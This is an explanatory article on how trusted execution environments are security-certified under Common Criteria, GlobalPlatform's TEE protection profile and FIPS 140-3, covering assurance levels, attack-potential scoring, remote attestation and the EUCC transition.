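# Security certification of trusted execution environments: Common Criteria, GlobalPlatform and FIPS 140-3

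## What does it mean for a trusted execution environment to be certified?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's other software, including its operating system. Phones use TEEs to guard payment credentials and fingerprint checks. Cloud providers use them to run customers' work on servers that the customers do not control, and NVIDIA has extended the idea to the GPUs that run large AI models. Customers cannot tell from outside whether the isolation works, so they can either trust the chipmaker or look for an independent evaluation.

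In security certification, an independent laboratory tests a named version of a product against written requirements, and a certification body decides, based on the laboratory's report, whether the product meets them. Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying security claims about almost any kind of IT product. GlobalPlatform, an industry association that writes standards for phones and other devices, runs a certification scheme with its own requirements for TEEs. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptography, so it covers only the parts of a TEE that encrypt, sign or handle keys.

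### What a TEE protects, and from whom

Encryption protects data in storage and data crossing a network, but a processor ordinarily needs data unencrypted in memory, where the operating system or an administrator can read it. TEEs are meant to protect data while it is being processed. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group at the Linux Foundation, gives a widely used definition. Under this definition, outsiders cannot view or alter data in use inside the TEE, and they cannot alter the code that runs there. Keeping the code secret is optional. The definition requires only "a level of assurance" of these properties and does not specify how high that level must be.

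Possible outsiders include other programs, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer), system administrators and even the owner of the hardware. A server TEE has to keep secrets from the people who own the server and can open its case.

The phone version of the trusted execution environment (TEE) came first. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, traces the earliest formal definition to a 2006 mobile-industry standard. On phones, the usual foundation is TrustZone, a feature of Arm's processor designs. It divides the chip into an ordinary side, which runs a full operating system such as Android, and a protected side for small security programs called trusted applications. The main threat in this setting is malware on the user's own phone. As the security training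 firm Azeria Labs explains, data can stay safe after an attacker has taken over the operating system's kernel only if special hardware enforces the separation. Arm's *GlobalPlatform based Trusted Execution Environment and TrustZone* (2013) lists cryptographic keys and user credentials as typical things to protect. GlobalPlatform's *Introduction to Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) adds that trusted applications must also be safe from one another, and estimates that devices worldwide held 5 billion TEE-enabled processors at the end of 2017.

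The operator of a rented server may be the attacker, so server TEEs encrypt the part of main memory that a workload uses. According to ANSSI, the processor decrypts data with a key specific to that workload as it reads them in, computes on them inside the isolated area, and encrypts them again as it writes them out. The main designs differ in how much software they protect. Intel SGX protects one piece of an application, which keeps the trusted code small enough to review but forces programmers to split the application in two. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect an entire virtual machine (a confidential virtual machine), so existing software runs unchanged, but users must trust a whole guest operating system. The market is moving towards the second design, and Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX after a coming generation of server chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out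 SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

GPUs began supporting confidential computing later. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) dates NVIDIA's support to its Hopper chips, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists it for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The GPU must be paired with a server processor that has TDX or AMD's equivalent (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). By default the GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory, so the two exchange data through a "bounce buffer", a stretch of shared memory that anyone on the machine can read but that holds only encrypted data. The GPU copies the data out and decrypts them internally. Newer equipment can skip the buffer and encrypt the link directly.

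The protections in "confidential computing mode" vary between GPU systems. In the eight-GPU Hopper servers that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, traffic between processor and GPU is encrypted, but traffic between GPUs is not. On Blackwell, both are encrypted. This matters for certification because a laboratory that had examined one arrangement would have learned rather little about the other.

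ANSSI sorts attackers into four kinds: another customer on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or a member of its supply chain. The main selling point of trusted execution environments is protection against the administrator, since ordinary virtual machines already keep customers apart reasonably well. ANSSI considers the technology a useful extra layer, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

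Accounts differ on which physical attacks a TEE should resist. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes "basic" attacks, such as tapping the connections between components or extracting the contents of chilled memory chips. It excludes long or invasive attacks on the processor, such as those using electron microscopes. Nertney and Mandakolathur set similar limits for NVIDIA's GPUs. ANSSI, by contrast, understands hardware vendors to exclude physical attacks explicitly, and tells users who fear targeted attacks by their cloud provider to change provider or buy their own machines. The consortium concedes that there are "grey areas" which some vendors count as in scope and others do not. Two products can therefore both meet a reasonable definition of a TEE but resist different attackers. The accounts agree more that a TEE offers little protection against a manufacturer that leaks its own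 keys, and none against an owner who cuts the power.

### Certification is not remote attestation

Newcomers often confuse certification with remote attestation, which server and GPU TEEs provide. Remote attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running now. The hardware produces a report that contains the processor model, the version of the firmware (the built-in software that operates the chip) and a hash, or fingerprint, of the running code. It signs the report with a key held in the hardware, and the manufacturer has signed that key. The user checks the chain of signatures back to the manufacturer, compares the report's contents with what they expected, and only then sends any secrets.

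Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI model over patient records on a rented GPU. It first requests an attestation report, which proves valid and shows that the GPU is genuine, in confidential mode, and running version 7 of the manufacturer's firmware. The hospital still doesn't know whether version 7 is secure, because the GPU would produce an equally valid report even if that version had a vulnerability.

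Now suppose that a laboratory examined the same GPU model two years earlier, with firmware version 5, and that a certification body issued a certificate. Unlike attestation, the certificate is evidence that skilled people attacked the product, within documented limits, and that it met the requirements. The hospital cannot tell from it whether the rented machine is genuine or what it is running this morning. The hospital benefits from both attestation and certification only if the attested version matches the certified one. Here the attested version is 7, so someone has to find out what changed since version 5.

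Attestation also depends on properties that laboratories test. A signed report is trustworthy only while the signing key stays secret, and ANSSI notes that hardware attacks have exposed such keys in the past. A valid signature does not show whether an attacker can extract the key from the chip, which has to be tested in a laboratory.

So far, certification and remote attestation have tended to be found in different TEEs. By October 2025, ANSSI had certified several TEEs under Common Criteria, but none of them could run a remote user's code and prove it through attestation. The agency notes that TrustZone does not provide that function. The server TEEs that do provide it had not been evaluated under Common Criteria by that date, and nobody had written a Common Criteria profile (a reusable set of requirements for one type of product) for secure remote execution.

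### Who does what

Every scheme involves the same four parties. The vendor makes the product and wants it certified. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue the certificate. The relying party, such as a hospital, a bank or a government buyer, acts on the result, usually without having had any contact with the laboratory.

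The vendor hires the laboratory that evaluates its product, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes for Common Criteria. This gives the laboratory a conflict of interest, so the schemes accredit laboratories and leave the final decision to someone else.

The route to a certificate is clearest for FIPS 140-3, because *Modules In Process*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes each stage. The vendor signs a contract with a laboratory and hands over its documents and the cryptographic module, which is the hardware, software or firmware that performs the cryptography. The laboratory tests the module and sends the results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), with a signed letter recommending validation. Once any fee due has been paid, government reviewers make a quick first check, put the submission in a queue, read it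 in full and return one consolidated set of comments. The laboratory answers them, with more testing if necessary, and this exchange can repeat. When all the comments are resolved, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and posts the validation on its public list. A vendor can advertise that its module is "in process" long before then, but NIST warns that being on the in-process list does not guarantee a certificate.

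Common Criteria follows the same pattern but involves more countries. Its website lists 18 countries whose schemes may issue certificates and another 18 that only recognise them. The United Kingdom moved from issuing certificates to only recognising them in 2019. Its cyber security centre said at the time, in a notice on Common Criteria's *News and Events* page, that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security and that British demand was limited.

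The European Union has since introduced a common scheme based on Common Criteria, the EUCC, which opened to vendors on 27 February 2025, according to the European Commission. National schemes in the EU had to stop issuing new certificates a year later. FMV, the defence agency that houses Sweden's scheme, expects private certification bodies to handle certification from now on, under procedures that let them put the international mark on an EUCC certificate.

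### The three schemes side by side

| | Common Criteria | GlobalPlatform | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory examines | The vendor's security claims about a defined product | A TEE, against GlobalPlatform's TEE profile | A cryptographic module only |
| Who issues the certificate | A national scheme; in the EU, a certification body under the EUCC | GlobalPlatform | The CMVP, run by the US and Canadian governments |
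| Names of the levels | EAL1 to EAL7; "substantial" and "high" under the EUCC | Basic and Enhanced | Security Levels 1 to 4 |
| Who recognises it | The 36 countries in the recognition agreement, within limits | Device makers and service providers that choose to ask for it | US and Canadian federal agencies |

Under the rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, member countries recognise one another's certificates up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product follows a profile that the members developed jointly. A product certified at EAL5 without such a profile therefore counts as EAL2 in other member countries. The certificate still accurately describes the laboratory's work, but those countries' governments have not agreed to rely on the evaluation beyond EAL2.

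US agencies take FIPS 140-3 seriously because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as plaintext. But the standard covers cryptographic modules, and a TEE also depends on isolation. A chip with a validated encryption engine could still let a malicious hypervisor manipulate the protected code into revealing secrets. The FIPS certificate would remain correct because the validation doesn't test for that attack.

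Readers of any TEE certificate need to find out which part of the product, which version and which attacker it covers. GlobalPlatform's *Security Evaluation Product Certificate* (2024), a one-page form for a real TEE, directly identifies the part and the version. The box for "TEE on SoC", meaning the TEE as it exists on the chip, is ticked, and the box for a TEE in a finished device is empty. The certificate applies only to the specified version, and only while GlobalPlatform keeps that version posted on its website. GlobalPlatform adds that it gives no endorsement or warranty.

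That form does not name the attacker, but refers the reader to version 1.3 of the TEE protection profile for the threats. In its 2018 introduction, GlobalPlatform said the profile at that time concentrated on weaknesses open to "widespread, software-based exploitation". That focus suits a phone maker worried about malware, but a hospital that distrusts the people running its rented server is worried about a different attacker and would need to read the profile before relying on the certificate.

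## How does a Common Criteria evaluation work, and what does an assurance level mean?

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor states what the product protects, from whom and under what conditions, and a laboratory looks for evidence that the product does so. An assurance level such as EAL4 describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked these claims, so a product can reach a high level even if its vendor claims very little.

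On 19 February 2026, the Dutch scheme certified an NVIDIA hypervisor for cars at EAL4 with one addition. This certification is a useful example because its documents are public. The details here come from *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, an entry in the sec-certs database, whose data is extracted automatically from certification documents. The certificate does not cover the confidential mode of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, but a GPU would go through the same evaluation steps.

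### The security target

The vendor sets out its claims in a security target, which the EU regulation behind the EUCC defines as a claim about one specific product (EUR-Lex, 2025). The vendor can adopt the requirements of a protection profile or write its own. The sec-certs entry for NVIDIA's hypervisor lists no protection profile.

That security target is 59 pages long and took 16 months to complete, from the first entry in its document history in August 2024 to version 2.7 in December 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA changed the scope of what the laboratory would examine, and revised the text after a code review and a change of product version.

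Security targets follow a fixed order, starting with the target of evaluation (TOE), the exact part and version under examination. The TOE can be much smaller than the product the customer buys. NVIDIA's security target, for example, offers no guarantees about the inside of a virtual machine, so an attacker who gets a virtual machine to run malicious instructions within itself is out of scope.

The vendor next defines the security problem by listing the threats the product must counter, any rules imposed by the organisation using it, and the assumptions made about its surroundings. From these, the vendor derives objectives for the product and for the place where it operates. It then translates the product's objectives into functional requirements, mostly taken from a standard catalogue. NVIDIA's list includes access control (FDP_ACC) and staying in a secure state after a failure (FPT_FLS.1).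 A separate list of assurance requirements sets out the evidence the vendor must hand over and the work the laboratory must do.

The assumptions in a security target deserve the closest reading because they can rule out attacks before any testing. Suppose the security target for a server processor assumes that the machine stands in a guarded room that only authorised staff can enter. If someone suggests attaching a probe to the memory connections, the evaluator can note that the guarded room prevents this and drop the attack from the test plan. Common Criteria's official corrections to the standard, *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), explicitly allow this, stating that restricting physical access to authorised users may make a tampering weakness unexploitable. That wording is in the instructions for AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding vulnerability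 analysis in the standard, so a processor could be vulnerable to the probe and still pass at that level.

The assumption that only authorised staff have physical access to the hardware is reasonable for a bank with its own server room. But if a hospital rents a server, the authorised staff are the cloud provider's employees, the people the hospital wants to shut out. A certificate that relies on this assumption gives the hospital no evidence that the product would resist a technician with a probe, whatever its assurance level.

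### What the laboratory does

The laboratory evaluates the security target first, because it cannot test a product against unclear or contradictory claims. It follows Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a 471-page manual that divides the evaluation into small "work units". The verbs in these units have fixed meanings. "Check" means to make a simple comparison that requires no expertise, while "examine" means to reach a verdict through expert analysis. An evaluator who finds a problem, or cannot understand a document, writes an observation report asking the vendor to resolve the issue.

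The evaluators then read the design documents, the user manuals and the vendor's account of how it develops and delivers the product. At EAL4 and above, they also see source code or its hardware equivalent. Functional testing shows whether the security functions work as the vendor describes. At EAL2 and above, the vendor supplies its own test results, and the laboratory repeats some of those tests and adds others.

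In vulnerability analysis, the evaluators check whether an attacker can get around functions that work correctly. They search public sources for known weaknesses in the product and its third-party components. From EAL2 upwards, they also study the design evidence to find new ones. For example, they might suspect that malformed input at an external interface could cause trouble, or that a buffer overflow could weaken the separation between two parts of the system. They try the plausible attacks in penetration tests and score any that work.

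Evaluators don't have to finish every attack. If an experiment reveals part of a secret key, they may estimate how an attacker would get the rest, provided they can show that the full attack is realistic. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that they also need not test weaknesses that only an attacker stronger than the one specified in the security target could exploit. It also tells them to search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more pass between their search and the final review of their report.

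A weakness that only an attacker stronger than the named one could exploit counts as a "residual vulnerability". The laboratory reports it with its score but does not fail the product for it, so a certified product can contain flaws that its evaluators knew about.

At the end of the evaluation, the laboratory sends its technical report to the certification body, which confirms or rejects the verdict and publishes a shorter certification report. For example, SGS Brightsight evaluated NVIDIA's hypervisor, and TrustCB's *Certification Report* (2026) gives the outcome in 11 pages.

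### EAL1 to EAL7

Assurance requirements come in numbered components. For example, ADV_TDS.1 requires a basic design description, and ADV_TDS.3 a modular one. An evaluation assurance level is a predefined package of these components. Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels, each requiring more than the one below.

| Level | Official name | Main additions | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker it must resist |
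|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests against a specification; needs no help from the vendor | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, vendor's own test results | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, security of the development site | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design, source code | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
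| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design, well-structured internals | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal high-level design; laboratory confirms all the vendor's tests | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

Common Criteria expects EAL2 to demand little beyond good commercial practice. It considers EAL4 the highest level that a vendor is likely to be able to afford for an existing product line, and regards EAL7 as practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits formal analysis. These two columns give the full contents of EAL2 and EAL4, the levels that matter most for international recognition:

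| Area | EAL2 (19 components) | EAL4 (24 components) |
|---|---|---|
| Security target | ASE_CCL.1, ECD.1, INT.1, OBJ.2, REQ.2, SPD.1, TSS.1 | The same seven |
| Development | ADV_ARC.1 security architecture; FSP.2 specification of security-enforcing interfaces; TDS.1 basic design | ADV_ARC.1; FSP.4 complete interface specification; IMP.1 source code or equivalent; TDS.3 modular design |
| Guidance | AGD_OPE.1 user guidance; PRE.1 installation and preparation | The same two |
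| Life cycle | ALC_CMC.2 and CMS.2 version control; DEL.1 delivery | ALC_CMC.4 and CMS.4 stricter version control; DEL.1; DVS.1 site security; LCD.1 life-cycle model; TAT.1 development tools |
| Tests | ATE_COV.1 coverage; FUN.1 vendor's tests; IND.2 laboratory's sample | ATE_COV.2 fuller coverage; DPT.1 tests of the design; FUN.1; IND.2 |
| Vulnerability analysis | AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 |

Neither column lists any security functions. A product that only stores one key could be certified at EAL6, a higher level than a full operating system certified at EAL4. The operating system would have far more protections, but the laboratory would have examined them less closely.

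Vendors can add components to a package or replace one with a stronger version, but they cannot remove any. A plus sign marks either change. The plus in NVIDIA's "EAL4+" stands for ALC_FLR.1, which covers the vendor's procedures for handling flaws after release. The vulnerability analysis is still AVA_VAN.3, as in plain EAL4, so the plus does not mean the product was tested against a stronger attacker.

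### Scoring an attack

The five AVA_VAN levels differ in how the evaluators search for weaknesses and in how strong an attacker the product must withstand. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluators survey publicly known weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.2, they also carry out their own analysis of the design evidence. AVA_VAN.3 requires a "focused" analysis that also covers the source code, but the evaluators don't have to plan it in advance. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 require a "methodical" analysis, so the evaluators must first set out what they will examine and how.

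Common Criteria measures an attacker's strength with a points system called attack potential. The evaluator scores an attack on each of five factors and adds up the scores.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
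| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

The total decides which claims a successful attack would defeat:

| Total | Attack potential | A successful attack means failure at |
|---|---|---|
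| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 only |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | No level |

The methodology includes a worked example with a PIN. Users choose at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. This leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possible four-digit PINs, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the counter resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. At that rate, the attack takes about 42 hours. A layman with no equipment could do this in a few days. The methodology gives the attack a single point, so a product that relied on these PIN rules would fail at every level.

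Here are two invented attacks on a server TEE. In the first, a malicious administrator sends malformed messages from the hypervisor to the TEE's firmware until the firmware reveals protected memory. An expert finds the weakness in three weeks, using published documentation and an ordinary computer. In the second, an attacker opens the processor and extracts a key with a laser bench and a separate probing station. This takes an expert two months, mostly practising on a handful of purchased chips, plus less than a day with the victim's machine. The attacker also needs a design document that the vendor shares only under a non-disclosure agreement.

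| | Software attack | Laboratory attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks: 4 | Two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 |
| **Total** | **10 (Enhanced-Basic)** | **24 (High)** |
| Levels that must resist it | AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4, AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.5 |

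A TEE certified at EAL2 could therefore contain the software flaw, and the evaluators could know about it. However, a small change in scoring could reverse the result. If the evaluators had judged that the expert needed only two weeks, the total would be 8 and the product would fail at every level. The score for the laboratory attack is also close to a threshold. If the attack required a second specialist, for example in cryptography, the expertise score would rise from 6 to 8 and the total to 26, and the product could pass AVA_VAN.5 despite the flaw.

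The methodology excludes an attack if its window of opportunity is "none", however few points it scores on the other factors. Its example is an attacker who needs two weeks beside a machine that guards regularly patrol. This reasoning could remove the laboratory attack from an evaluation, but not the software attack, because the methodology does not allow the argument where an attacker can reach the product over a network.

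The numbers are conventions, and the methodology describes them as "not mathematically proven". Evaluators may choose values between the steps. The methodology also states that several weaknesses which each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together, and that schemes may need to adjust the values for particular technologies. Some have done so. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a separate table for one class of hardware in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), and GlobalPlatform wrote a variant for TEEs, AVA_TEE. An attack that scores 20 under one table may not score 20 under another, so readers need to know which table the laboratory used.

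### Who accepts the certificate

Under the international arrangement, the CCRA, members normally recognize one another's results only up to EAL2. That level includes AVA_VAN.2, which tests resistance to an attacker with Basic attack potential, so members have agreed to rely on one another's results only against such an attacker. The same limit applies to NVIDIA's hypervisor, although it passed at EAL4.

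An older agreement among European countries, SOG-IS, provides for recognition at higher assurance levels in certain technical domains. According to TrustCB, the first signatories were Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and Italy joined in December 2010.

ENISA drew heavily on SOG-IS experience in designing the EUCC, which is now replacing the national schemes. NVIDIA's certificate was issued eight days before the Dutch scheme's deadline for issuing certificates, which is given in TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*.

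EUCC evaluations use the same criteria and methodology, but each certificate carries one of two levels, "substantial" or "high". The level depends on the vulnerability analysis. According to k-candidate's notes on the scheme (2025), AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 count as "substantial", and AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 count as "high". Certification bodies and laboratories need accreditation for either level, and a further authorisation for "high". Certificates last five years.

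The "high" EUCC level can mislead buyers because a product can earn it with AVA_VAN.3, which requires resistance only to attackers of Enhanced-Basic potential. An attacker of High potential, such as the one with the laser bench, could defeat the product without contradicting the certificate, so buyers need the AVA_VAN number as well as the EUCC level.

The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), accepts products for evaluation against protection profiles it has approved, rather than to an EAL. One example is its *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2025), which covers hypervisors. These profiles generally require "exact conformance", so a vendor can't add claims that the profile doesn't provide for. They also include specific test activities for each requirement.

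ISO (2022), in a technical report on the new edition of Common Criteria, distinguishes "specification-based" evaluation from "attack-based" evaluation. NIAP's method is of the first kind, and an EAL4 evaluation in the Netherlands is of the second. Specification-based results are easier to compare because laboratories follow a common script. An attack-based evaluation depends more on the people doing it, but gives good evaluators more freedom to find weaknesses that a script would miss. Under NIAP's approach, a vendor also cannot get a product certified if no suitable profile exists, and ANSSI found none for secure remote execution.

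### CC:2022 and the transition

The current edition, CC:2022, was the first major revision since 2017. It expanded the standard from three parts to five, adding volumes for evaluation methods and for packages such as the EALs. It also moved exact conformance from an addendum into the standard itself, and introduced "multi-assurance" evaluation, in which different parts of one product can have different assurance requirements. A vendor could in principle use this to have the part of a TEE that holds its keys examined more closely than the rest. According to Common Criteria's *Publications* page, member organisations treat EALs from different editions as equivalent, so they treat an EAL4 certificate from the older version 3.1 as equivalent to one from CC:2022.

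The changeover is running late. Common Criteria's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) set three main dates:

- Most new evaluations under version 3.1 had to start by 30 June 2024.
- Evaluations against exact-conformance profiles could start under version 3.1 until 31 December 2025.
- Security targets written for CC:2022 may still use version 3.1 profiles until 31 December 2027.

Laboratories may also re-evaluate version 3.1 products for up to two years after the original certification. ANSSI applies the same rules to certificates under SOG-IS.

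The second deadline slipped because the groups that write the joint profiles had not finished converting them. Japan's certification scheme, JISEC, now accepts version 3.1 applications that use those profiles until six months after each profile's replacement appears, according to its *CC/CEM* page, updated in April 2026. So a certificate issued in late 2026 may still be based on the 2017 edition. Laboratories using the new edition must also apply its corrections, which reached 263 pages in October 2025.

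### Does evaluation reward paperwork?

Critics have long complained that Common Criteria certificates reflect a vendor's willingness to produce documents more than the security of its product. The assurance packages partly support this complaint. Of the 24 components in EAL4, four concern tests and one concerns vulnerability analysis. The other 19 deal with the security target, design evidence, manuals and development procedures. A vendor that moves from EAL2 to EAL3 takes on more of this work, but the evaluation assumes an attacker of the same strength, since both levels use AVA_VAN.2. The same is true of the step from EAL6 to EAL7, which share a higher AVA_VAN component.

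*Certification of the Trusted Execution Environment* (Lavatelli and Sibert, 2013), presented at a conference of evaluators and certifiers, explains GlobalPlatform's choice of assurance level. GlobalPlatform chose EAL2 because the rules for higher levels were too complex to apply to the design of a phone's main processor. But it wanted TEEs to resist a stronger attacker than EAL2 requires, so it raised the attack potential to Enhanced-Basic, the strength that goes with EAL4. It did not adopt AVA_VAN.3, the standard component for that attack potential, because AVA_VAN.3 requires access to the implementation, which a laboratory might struggle to get.

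Evaluators can reasonably reply that their methodology connects reading the documents to testing the product. As they read the design and the manuals, they look for "areas of concern" to attack later. A laboratory that understands a design can find in weeks what an outsider, who has to guess how the product works, might need months to discover. The scoring reflects this, and an attack that depends on the vendor's most closely guarded information gets 11 points for that factor alone.

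This argument gives a good reason to read design documents before attacking a product. It is a weaker defence of the EAL as a headline number, because the EAL combines the quality of the vendor's records with the strength of the attacker, and the records can improve without the attacker getting stronger. Someone deciding whether to trust a TEE would learn more from the AVA_VAN component and the list of assumptions, both in the security target.

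## What does the GlobalPlatform protection profile require of a TEE?

GlobalPlatform's protection profile requires a TEE to protect its code, keys and data from the device's ordinary operating system, and to protect the trusted applications inside it from one another. GlobalPlatform wrote the profile for phones. When it published the first version, it addressed handset makers and gave premium content and mobile wallets as examples of services that needed a secure environment (GlobalPlatform, 2014). Version 1.2, *TEE Protection Profile* (2014), was the first that ANSSI certified under Common Criteria, so vendors can use the profile in national schemes as well as in GlobalPlatform's own.

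The current version, 1.3, dates from July 2020. ANSSI (2020) judged all its changes minor. GlobalPlatform updated the profile to the latest Common Criteria text at the time, added missing definitions, renamed the modules and the attack levels, and improved the description of software attacks. GlobalPlatform seems not to have replaced the profile since. Its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists no new TEE profile among the year's publications, only a programming interface and a paper on software countermeasures.

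GlobalPlatform's TEE profile is still based on the 2017 edition of Common Criteria, and under the transition policy vendors can use such profiles in new evaluations only until the end of 2027. GlobalPlatform has moved faster on secure elements, the separate tamper-resistant chips in bank cards and SIMs. Bernabeu reports in *Enabling Next-Generation Secure Elements Using New Protection Profiles* that the secure element profile was approved under the newer edition, CC:2022, in December 2025.

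### What a certified TEE must do

GlobalPlatform's *TEE Certification Process* (2017) defines the target of evaluation as the chip, the firmware that starts it, the trusted operating system with its drivers, and the software that passes messages to and from the ordinary side. The target excludes the ordinary operating system, its apps, and the trusted applications, so a serious bug in a trusted application, such as a bank's payment application, does not contradict the TEE's certificate.

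The assets are the things an attacker would want to steal or change: the trusted applications' code, data and keys, the TEE's firmware, and the root secrets in the hardware. The profile sets security objectives for protecting these assets and turns the objectives into functional requirements. The table lists the main requirements, the kind of attack each one counters, and how one certified product, Xuantie TEE from the Chinese chip designer T-Head, meets them. The product details come from GlobalPlatform's *Certificate of Security Evaluation Xuantie TEE version 1.0* (2024) and its attached report.

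| Requirement | Attack it counters | How Xuantie TEE meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the ordinary operating system | Malware that controls the phone reads a key from the TEE's memory | The processor has a protected side, and only the trusted operating system can reach some hardware connections |
| Isolation between trusted applications | A malicious trusted application reads a payment application's data | The trusted operating system separates applications from one another and from itself |
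| Secure start-up | An attacker installs altered firmware, or an old version with a known flaw | The chip checks an RSA signature on the firmware and refuses downgrades |
| Authentic applications | An attacker loads a forged trusted application | The TEE checks a signature against the device maker's certificate |
| Protected storage | An attacker edits stored data or copies them to another device | The TEE encrypts data with AES, using a key tied to the chip and different for each application |
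| Random numbers | An attacker predicts a new key | A physical noise source seeds a generator of a type that NIST approves |
| Device identity | An attacker passes one device off as another | T-Head sets the material for the identifier when it manufactures the chip |

The profile defines its own requirements for secure start-up (FPT_INI.1) and random number generation (FCS_RNG.1) because the standard Common Criteria catalogue had none, as ANSSI (2015) notes in its report on version 1.2.

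The identity requirement only gives the device an identifier. The functions that the laboratory evaluated in Xuantie include no way to prove the device's identity, or what software it is running, to a remote customer.

### Optional modules

Vendors can add modules to the core profile. ANSSI certified the core on its own, with either the "TEE Time and Rollback" or the "TEE Debug" module, and with both.

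The first module deals with an attacker who saves a copy of the TEE's stored data and restores it later. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the old copy is genuine and was encrypted with the right key. If the data include a count of wrong PIN guesses, the attacker can use up the guesses, restore the old count and start again. The module requires full protection against such rollback. It also requires a persistent clock that never runs backwards, whereas the core profile requires only a clock that works within one running instance of a trusted application. Refusing old firmware is separate from protecting stored data, and Xuantie does it without the module.

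The debug module is for TEEs that give access to debugging functions. Engineers use these functions to look inside a running system, and an attacker could do the same. T-Head certified Xuantie without this module and keeps debug mode off on production devices.

According to its *TEE Biometric System PP-Module*, GlobalPlatform later wrote a third module for the system that checks a user's biometrics and has since aligned it with version 1.3.

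### AVA_TEE.2 and its scoring

GlobalPlatform wrote the AVA_TEE.2 component to raise the assumed attack potential to Enhanced-Basic while staying at EAL2. ANSSI explains that the laboratory must carry out both AVA_TEE.2 and the AVA_VAN.2 that comes with EAL2, and that AVA_TEE.2 uses a scoring table from the profile itself. Certificates against version 1.3 of the profile use the name AVA_VAN_AP.3, presumably because of the renaming that ANSSI recorded in 2020, but the attack potential is still Enhanced-Basic.

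The general Common Criteria table produces one score for finding and carrying out an attack. GlobalPlatform's table scores the two stages separately and adds the results. The stages are identification, which includes discovering a weakness and building the tools, and exploitation, which is using the attack on a victim's device. In both stages the evaluator considers time, expertise, knowledge of the product, tools and the number of sample devices.

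In the scheme's early years, a TEE had to resist every attack that scored below 21 points. For example, an attack rated 13 points for identification and 4 for exploitation scored 17, so the TEE had to withstand it. If the same attack was rated 9 points for exploitation, the total was 22, and the TEE could pass even if the attack succeeded. On the general table, a score of 17 falls in the Moderate band.

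Splitting the score makes sense for phones because an expert may spend months on a weakness and then put the exploit in an app that a million people install. Separate scoring helps evaluators recognise such attacks, which are the profile's main concern.

It also largely determines which physical and side-channel attacks count. A side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect signs such as power use or timing. Suppose a researcher recovers a key by measuring the power consumption of her own phone. If every phone of that model shares the key, anyone can exploit the result with software alone, and the attack may well stay within the limit. If each phone has its own key, the attacker must steal and measure each one, which raises the exploitation score and may put the attack outside the limit. Laboratories test hardware as well as software, and the one that evaluated Xuantie carried out both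 kinds of penetration test. But the profile requires resistance to a lower attack potential than the High level expected of secure elements, which excludes the most elaborate laboratory attacks.

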